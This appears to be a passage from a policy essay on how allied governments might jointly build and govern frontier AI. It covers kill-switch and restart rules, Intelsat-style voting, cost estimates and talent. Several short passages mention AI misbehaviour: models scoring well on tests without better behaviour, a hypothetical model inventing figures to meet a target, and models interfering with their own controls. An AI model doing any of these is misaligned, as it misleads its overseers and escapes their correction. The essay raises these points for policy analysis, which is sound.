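If a joint project adopted this arrangement unchanged, all of these people would answer to the senior partner's company. The junior partners would learn of a halt only when the system stopped working for them. Because each request needs approval, the switch that stops a dangerous experiment could also stop a partner's tax office from using the system during a trade dispute. OpenAI built Control Room for its own research, but Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, notes that the company can already take down the models it serves to outside customers.

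The rule that everything stops when the central service fails also needs rethinking outside a laboratory. An unnecessary halt wastes some chip time in research, but it could kill people when a hospital uses the model to sort emergency calls. If the central service were on another continent, a damaged undersea cable would be enough to cause such a halt.

Allies have argued before over who controls shared strategic systems. When Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, allied pilots flew the aircraft but Americans kept the codes. Britain had a more equal arrangement for the American Thor missiles on its soil between 1958 and 1963. Launching one required a British officer and an American officer each to turn a key, so either country could prevent a launch. With an AI system, the danger is that it fails to stop, so the equivalent rule would let either partner halt it alone.

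Deciding who may restart a paused system is harder than deciding who may pause it. If restarting requires every partner's consent, the senior partner can turn a brief pause into a permanent cut-off by refusing. A reasonable compromise would set separate restart rules for the joint training run and for each partner's daily use.

| Question | Joint training run | A partner's own copy in daily use |
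|---|---|---|
| Who may stop it? | The monitors, the staff on duty or any partner | The partner using it. The senior partner may do so only for a short list of emergencies |
| How long does a stop last? | Until a joint panel has reviewed it | A fixed period, such as 72 hours, unless the panel extends it |
| Who may restart it? | The panel, by majority | The partner using it, once the period ends |
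| What if the link to the central service fails? | The run stops | A local service run by the partner takes over |

The senior partner could fairly object that a copy breaking into foreign computer networks would do most of its damage long before any panel met. An emergency right to stop the copy answers this objection, provided that the list of emergencies is narrow and somebody records the reason for every order. The junior partner could still lose use of its copy for 72 hours at a time, so it should keep an older model ready. Once the panel has dismissed a halt, the junior partner should also be able to reject a new one ordered for the same reason. Otherwise, the senior partner could renew the order every three days.

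Giving more people the power to stop a system increases the risk of unnecessary stoppages. An attacker who stole one partner's credentials could halt everyone's work, and seven governments will have more false alarms between them than one. For a training run, this risk is worth accepting. The September incident also suggests that partners should agree beforehand on what a reviewer must do when an alert arrives, and practise it, because there is much more room for confusion among seven governments than within one company.

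Contracts would matter less if the kill switch were built into the chips. Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, called for such switches in 2025, arguing that safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware will carry out its commands (TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*). A hardware switch makes sense as protection against a model that interferes with its own controls, but whoever held the keys could halt any model running on those chips, including one that a partner had trained by itself. A junior partner that imports its chips should therefore ask who would hold the keys, and the same suspicion that Pakistani officials had about American locks may arise.

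### Copying a published training method

Some safety methods are published, and anyone can use them. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas of their own. Training them on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A partner with its own weights and a competent post-training team could try all of these methods without asking Anthropic.

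The same experiments show how the partner could misjudge its own model. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases resembling the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. A ministry that copied the method and got an excellent score on the published test could not tell from that score alone whether its model was better or had only learned what the test looks like.

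In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed how it behaved only in narrow settings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm and depends heavily on isolation and monitoring during training.

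Although the method is free, testing whether it worked is expensive. For example, a tax agency might train its model on ethical advice in English and then have it work through thousands of files in Portuguese, with a daily target for closing them. The agency needs to know whether the model will invent a missing figure to meet the target without disclosing it. Its testers would have to build realistic files, including some that cannot honestly be closed, and compare the model's behaviour before and after the training. They should repeat these tests whenever the agency fine-tunes the model.

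The tests must also stay secret from the people who train the model. If partners put all their tests in a common store, as the Paris Call's signatories may do with some of theirs, the questions will eventually end up in training data and high scores will mean little. Each partner should therefore hold back some tests, even from close allies. It can still use them on the others' models, because early experiments cited by Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a secure computing environment can run a test without revealing the questions.

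## Designs for joint frontier AI projects

Researchers have published several plans for governments to train a frontier model together. Some would put the United States in charge, and others would leave it out. The members of any such project would have to settle who pays, who holds the weights, who supplies the chips and who controls safety decisions. A state considering joining should also ask which members could train the next model alone if the partnership broke up.

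### An American-led partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Canada, and the leading AI and chip companies. Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 programme, which has tiers of access, and considers this a better guide than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because CERN's work has little military use and rival states can safely do it together.

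Governments and companies would share the cost. They would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance, building one cluster in the United States and training one model on it. If the pilot worked, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. American security agencies would guard the site. Members would use the model over the internet or have the weights sent to a licensed body in their own country, which could fine-tune the model and sell access to it. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations while inspectors check that nobody diverts it.

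Washington would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or, as a last resort, leave. But in the later stages chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else, so an ally that left would have an old model and old chips. Only the United States could train the next model alone. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the wartime atomic bomb project but had no say in its decisions and no access to the bomb afterwards. Belfield expects allies to insist on better terms this time, but the proposal gives them no vote to enforce those terms.

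Belfield gives the F-35's initial research and development cost as $400 billion and calls this comparable to the cost of a computing cluster for the largest training run that might be possible by 2030. The figure appears to be the cost of the whole acquisition programme, which the Pentagon estimated at about $400 billion in the 2010s, most of it for buying more than 2,400 aircraft for American forces. Development accounted for roughly $55 billion to $60 billion, of which the foreign partners contributed less than $5 billion.

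The error matters because cost-sharing is the first advantage Belfield claims for including allies. If allies paid the same proportion of a $400 billion cluster as they did of the F-35's development, the United States would save a little over $30 billion and still have to pay the rest. The argument about supplies is better. The United States needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and Korean memory, and its allies could in theory keep these for their own project. Belfield admits that this threat is weak because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

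Belfield also ranks the allied partnership against a private project and a purely American government one. The partnership comes first on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, but a later event supports the one on feasibility. In June 2026, Washington suspended foreign access to Fable 5 without consulting its allies, which suggests it was unlikely to build the next model with them.

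### A partnership without the United States or China

Abecassis and colleagues want the other capable states to build their own model together. Charles Martinet of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative led the drafting of their Blueprint, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is among its 29 authors. The Blueprint calls the prospective members "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. It compares four strategies for such countries.

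| Strategy | Would it reach the frontier? | Would it protect sovereignty? | Is it affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Nearly, but several months late, and the supplier can restrict access | Poorly. The supplier can refuse service or change the licence | Cheap at first, with a high cost in dependence later |
| Adopt open models | No. They are more than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Partly | Cheap |
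| Back national champions | No. Each country's effort is too small | Partly, though the companies may need foreign owners | Expensive, because each country builds the same things |
| Form a multinational partnership | Yes, with pooled resources and well-chosen research | Yes, through joint control and guaranteed access | Yes, because members share the cost |

The partnership is the only strategy that does well on all three questions, but the comparison is not quite fair. The first three rows describe how existing strategies have performed, while the fourth describes what the partnership would achieve if it went to plan. Abecassis and colleagues added the partnership to a table they adapted from another group's paper. A joint project can also end up fragmented, as the FCAS partners discovered.

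All four strategies require computing power, and the most important qualification is in the endnotes, where Abecassis and colleagues concede that in practice this means American chips. They add that their hopes for European computing assume continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies, and that escaping this dependence would take a separate investment in chipmaking. Their partnership would still be much safer than a subscription, since chips that members already own would keep working during a dispute. But Washington could stop the partnership from growing, and it would then soon fall behind other frontier developers.

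Europe is building more slowly than the Blueprint assumed, even with American chips available. The Blueprint expected five of the planned "gigafactories" by 2027, but the European Commission did not open the tender until 30 July 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Commission now wants up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money in total, and the first should be running around mid-2028.

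In the design by Abecassis and colleagues, members could contribute money, computing time, data or staff, and would get rights in proportion. The work would take place at a few core sites, fewer than the number of members, under appointed leaders free to decide quickly. The design leaves the founders to choose whether to license the model to members, run it centrally or publish it, and doesn't specify who could stop a dangerous release. A junior partner would need to know both before it could judge whether the project was worth joining.

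### Intelsat

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, take as their model a satellite project from the 1960s. They write that the United States could have built a global satellite network alone but chose to share one with its allies. It wanted a quick success in the space race, influence in developing countries, and an alternative to a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia that created Intelsat to own the satellites. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had set up for the purpose, managed them.

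A member's votes depended on how much it used the system. At first the founders estimated use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because its calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico counted. The United States began with just over 60 per cent of the votes. New members could take at most 17 per cent between them, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

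Fourteen kinds of important decision required more than a bare majority. For these, the United States needed the support of partners holding another 12.5 per cent. For some, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

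All Intelsat member states had free access to its inventions and technical data. Their companies could expect contracts in proportion to their country's investment only if their price and quality were competitive, which made the rule much weaker than juste retour.

The Europeans accepted American control at first because the interim agreement promised a renegotiation, and everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink by then. The permanent treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, regardless of how much the United States used the system, and COMSAT's role as manager ended in 1979. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell further, to about a quarter in the 1980s.

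Shared inventions did not make the Europeans independent, because they had no rocket of their own for launching communications satellites. A 1965 presidential order barred the United States from launching any that competed with Intelsat. When France and Germany built Symphonie, the United States launched it in 1974 on the condition that it be experimental and carry no commercial traffic. After Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in 1979, the Europeans could launch whatever satellites they wanted. Members of an AI project could be similarly dependent if they had all the training code but no chips.

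MacAskill later turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposal is the most specific of the three, though MacAskill calls it tentative and does not plan to develop it further.

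The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the model, and no member could carry out a very large training run elsewhere without the project's approval. Half of the computing power would be in the United States. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Each founder's leaders would also have access to a kill switch for the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once the model is ready.

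Votes would depend on shares in the project rather than use of it. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could reach that threshold alone if companies, whose shares would carry no votes, bought all of the 23 per cent open to outsiders and only voting shares counted. It would then hold 52 out of 77, just over two-thirds. MacAskill's explanation also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

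Fixed shares also remove the feature of Intelsat that most helped its junior members, which was that they could earn more votes by using the system more. Junior members of the AI project would have to wait for a permanent agreement, as Intelsat's members did for nine years. That agreement would be due within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

| Question | Belfield's partnership | The Blueprint | Forethought's draft treaty |
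|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The United States, its allies and companies | Members, in money or in kind | Members and outside investors, with the largest share from the United States |
| Who holds the weights? | The American site, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states | Undecided | Each founder holds an encrypted part |
| Who supplies the chips? | Companies in member states, in time perhaps only to the partnership | Mostly American companies, from outside the partnership | Companies in member states, and Taiwan, which would not be a founder |
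| Who controls safety decisions? | The US government, after consulting allies | Undecided, beyond general oversight by members | A two-thirds majority, which the United States can block |
| Who could train the next model alone? | The United States | Perhaps a state with a core site, if it could get chips | The hired company, though the treaty would forbid it |

None of the three plans reserves places on the training team for junior partners' engineers. Without such places, a junior partner could own part of a frontier model for years and learn little about how to build one.

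### What governments have begun

Canada has done more than most middle-sized countries to combine its AI resources with those of other countries. In December 2024 its government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses, to help pay for computing power in a new Canadian data centre operated by the American company CoreWeave. Cohere has since combined with Aleph Alpha, a German company that shifted in 2024 from building general-purpose models to helping businesses and governments use AI.

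The combined company could be useful to both countries. Cohere lets customers run its models on their own servers, so a ministry could keep working during a dispute with a foreign supplier. Canada subsidised a company's computing, and two companies then merged. This is not joint development by states, because neither government is responsible for the design and the shareholders own the result. It would become joint development if Canada and Germany ordered a model together, agreed on what it should do and put their own engineers on the team.

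In October 2026, Canada joined EuroHPC, the programme through which European states buy and run supercomputers together. One of these machines, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips. The researchers who win time on the machines decide what to build, so EuroHPC is joint infrastructure rather than a joint AI project. It could still be a sensible first step towards one, because its members will have practised dividing costs and computing time.

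The planned EFAI laboratory is the most likely of these efforts to lead to joint development, because seven states intend to fund a single research organisation. They have yet to settle its research programme, which will determine whether they design a model together.

### The price of reaching the frontier

Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier developer. The largest item is $275 billion to $300 billion for some three million chips and the data centres to house them. Staff would cost $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go towards keeping the support of voters and industries, through measures such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions with data centres. Leicht calls these payments bribes, though governments have made similar ones for other reasons.

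Leicht warns that the figures may be far off. The essay allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers over four years, but at $5 million to $8 million a year each, they would cost less than $5 billion. Correcting this barely changes the total. The project would spend $125 billion a year, more than the whole estimated cost of FCAS.

Abecassis and colleagues hope to get by with fewer resources by choosing research that depends less on scale, such as new approaches to reasoning and reliability. Leicht thinks this might work but would not risk huge public spending on it, because a company with more chips can test more ideas and is more likely to find the new approach first. If outsiders did find it first, they would still need a lot of computing to use it before the larger companies copied them. Leicht seems right about the odds, but his argument does not rule out a few smaller investments by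 governments that can't raise $500 billion anyway.

Speed is as serious a problem as money. Leicht thinks a well-run project might take about two years from launch to deploy a frontier model. Forethought points out that Intelsat's founders were able to sign their interim agreement two years after Congress passed the law behind it, partly because they kept the group small and put off the hardest disputes. AI partners could copy this by agreeing only on the first training run. But COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the signing, and a group without an American laboratory would have no such head start. Postponing disputes is also riskier for a junior partner in AI than it was for the Europeans in Intelsat, who expected to be stronger by the time they renegotiated. A junior AI partner might be weaker by then if the senior partner's lead had grown.

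### Finding the people

Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruiting talent. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers listed under machine learning on Google Scholar either came from outside the United States and China or worked outside them. A joint project with a good cause and good salaries might "call home" many of these people. However, the count includes anyone born elsewhere who now works in California and may be happy to stay there. It also covers every other country, including many that would never join. Citations are also a poor guide to who can fix a failing training run.

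Leicht proposes hiring about 3,000 technical staff, mostly from the leading laboratories, and paying them cash for the company shares they give up by leaving. They would bring know-how that their old employers never published, which Leicht compares to legal industrial espionage. This approach may not work for much longer, because the laboratories increasingly keep their teams' work separate, so each researcher who leaves knows less.

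A new project would also lack good AI agents, which already do much of the work at the leading developers. Leicht budgets $3 billion to rent foreign agents for the first 18 months but admits that American companies may refuse to sell them to a competitor. The lack of agents alone would make the project start more slowly than its rivals, however well it paid its people.

### Who leads

The FCAS partners failed partly because nobody had settled what the lead company could decide alone. Belfield and MacAskill would avoid this problem by giving the United States most of the power, which junior partners may accept because they have no better offer. The problem is harder to solve among more equal states. Leicht would choose about seven founders from several member countries for their research records, and let them run the project like a private laboratory. Each government would appoint a senior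 politician to deal with the founders, but would have no part in technical decisions. Companies such as Mistral and Cohere would contribute staff but would not lead, because Leicht believes top researchers think these companies have already failed to reach the frontier. The companies' home governments would probably resist their exclusion from leadership.

Brookings compares two earlier European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering an aircraft, its own money, and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, which was supposed to create a European alternative to the American cloud companies, never produced a serious competitor. It had an association to write standards, little capital, and no one in particular responsible for a product.

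Airbus shows that a joint project can keep its expertise after losing a member state. The British government withdrew in 1969, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed and went on making the wings. Airbus is a misleading guide, however, to how much delay is acceptable in a joint AI project. It sold few aircraft for its first several years, and governments could wait because an airliner remains useful for decades, whereas an AI model that was two years late might be worth very little.

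Members might also leave because the United States made them a better offer. Leicht suggests that Washington could tempt Britain with data centres and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join in the first place. The proposed remedy is to make members irrevocably commit most of their money and computing at the start, and lose their shares if they leave early. This would help hold the coalition together but make states less willing to join, especially if their parliaments had not yet seen the project produce results.

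To keep American chips coming, the coalition would threaten to withhold European lithography machines and materials if Washington cut off the supply. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which needs those machines to get its chips made, would then lobby for the coalition in Washington. Nvidia might do so, but the coalition would have used its best bargaining asset on one project and could not also use it to demand access to American models.

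### Sharing weights without spreading danger

Belfield would protect the weights from theft by keeping training in the United States and having inspectors check the organizations that receive copies. Security rules at many government sites require staff to be citizens, and some staff to have been born in the country. If the partnership applied those rules unchanged, allied engineers could not work on the model their governments were paying for.

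MacAskill's proposal to divide the weights would protect the partners from each other as well as from thieves. Cryptographers can split an encryption key among nine holders so that any six can rebuild it but five learn nothing about it. But the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and half of those chips would be on American soil. The other founders would therefore have to trust the hardware to keep the weights secret even from whoever controlled the building. Nobody has shown that such hardware could withstand a determined government.

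A joint project might also spread dangerous capabilities more widely, even without theft. The Blueprint's partnership would add another developer of models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and another competitor with a reason to hurry. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a careful project would attract researchers who dislike the big companies' secrecy, and that rivals would have to behave better to keep such researchers. This is possible, but a partnership that had spent hundreds of billions and was still six months behind would be under the same pressure to cut corners. The members could reduce the danger more reliably by deciding early not to publish the weights of their most capable models.

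Belfield and MacAskill expect their designs to reduce the danger by bringing most or all frontier training into one project, which could then slow down. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable. But if every frontier model came from one American-led project, junior partners would have no other supplier, and their fallback would be worse than it is today.

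### Whether following behind is enough

A cheaper alternative is to use open models, or to support a company that stays several months behind the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues accept that this may be adequate for many commercial purposes, but their main worry is that it will not last. They expect that as models become more dangerous, security agencies will press developers to stop publishing them, leaving followers with less to copy. A follower will also earn less than the leaders while its costs keep rising, so governments may have to subsidise it indefinitely.

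Leicht argues that a second-rate model is not worth the cost of a large joint project, whether or not the United States restricts access to its best models. If it does and those models prove decisive, a second-rate model will not protect anyone. If it doesn't, a state would do better to buy the American models and spend the money on using them well.

Much of what happens in practice falls between the argument's two cases. The suspension of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, and customers managed with older models. A supplier might also raise its prices or attach political conditions to a renewal. In such a dispute, a state with a tolerable model of its own would get better terms, as in the hold-up example, even if it never stopped using the American one. That would justify building a modest follower, but not one costing $500 billion.

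In another essay, Leicht allows for such a fallback. European allies could jointly sustain a developer like Mistral in case of a complete cut-off, and run their most sensitive systems in their own secure data centres. For everything else, they would import American models under long-term agreements between governments, offering sites for data centres in return for guaranteed access. Using several suppliers would protect them against price rises and shortages, but less well against a US government order restricting access.

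The same essay warns that a national champion can do harm by appearing to succeed. A government that has paid for one will be tempted to make its civil servants use the champion's model, even if it is worse than the alternatives, and to put off other measures because the company reports good progress. Governments could avoid much of this by letting ministries buy whichever model works best and paying the follower separately for being ready in an emergency.

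### Narrower cooperation

Other researchers propose that middle powers cooperate in a few chosen areas. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* finds that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, and recommends spreading the risk among suppliers and partners. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that middle powers could partner with leading laboratories developing smaller, more efficient models. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths.

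The most developed design is the September 2026 Brookings proposal for "modular sovereignty". Members would share what needs scale, including some large training runs, computing, testing and carefully governed data, but each would keep control of its own applications. The shared work would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other physical systems, where American companies are less entrenched than in offices.

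China is the stronger competitor there. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, roughly four and a half times as many as Japan. Brookings therefore advises against competing on price. A port or hospital may refuse to let a Chinese system control its equipment, however cheap the system is, so a trusted supplier could charge more in those markets.

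The proposal would begin with Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots. Factories could help train the models without sending their raw data elsewhere, which makes it easier for competing companies to take part. South Korea could contribute memory chips and experience in building models, and Europe could contribute money and large industrial customers. Members would get access in return for their contributions, and no single state could block a major decision.

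Guaranteed orders are the most original part of the plan. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money available for the gigafactories. If they promised to spend even a small part of that on the joint project's products, companies could borrow against the orders, much as Airbus relied on its first customers. Procurement law limits how far governments may favour particular suppliers, but it has exceptions for security.

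Narrower cooperation could still be expensive. Brookings thinks a credible effort would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, which is close to Leicht's estimate for a full frontier project and far above the tens of billions that governments can plausibly find now. The money would pay for power, chips and factory equipment as well as models, so members would have more than a model that might soon be out of date. They could also start with one product and stop if it failed, whereas Leicht's project is worth little unless it reaches the frontier.

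Dependence on American chips would remain a weakness. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's, and Brookings suggests only partial remedies, such as joint stockpiles and more efficient training. Noetra's timetable is also slow, with its main model for robots not due until around 2030, but this gives other countries time to join before the most instructive work begins. If Germany or South Korea promised to buy the finished systems, it should ask in return that its engineers join the team training them.
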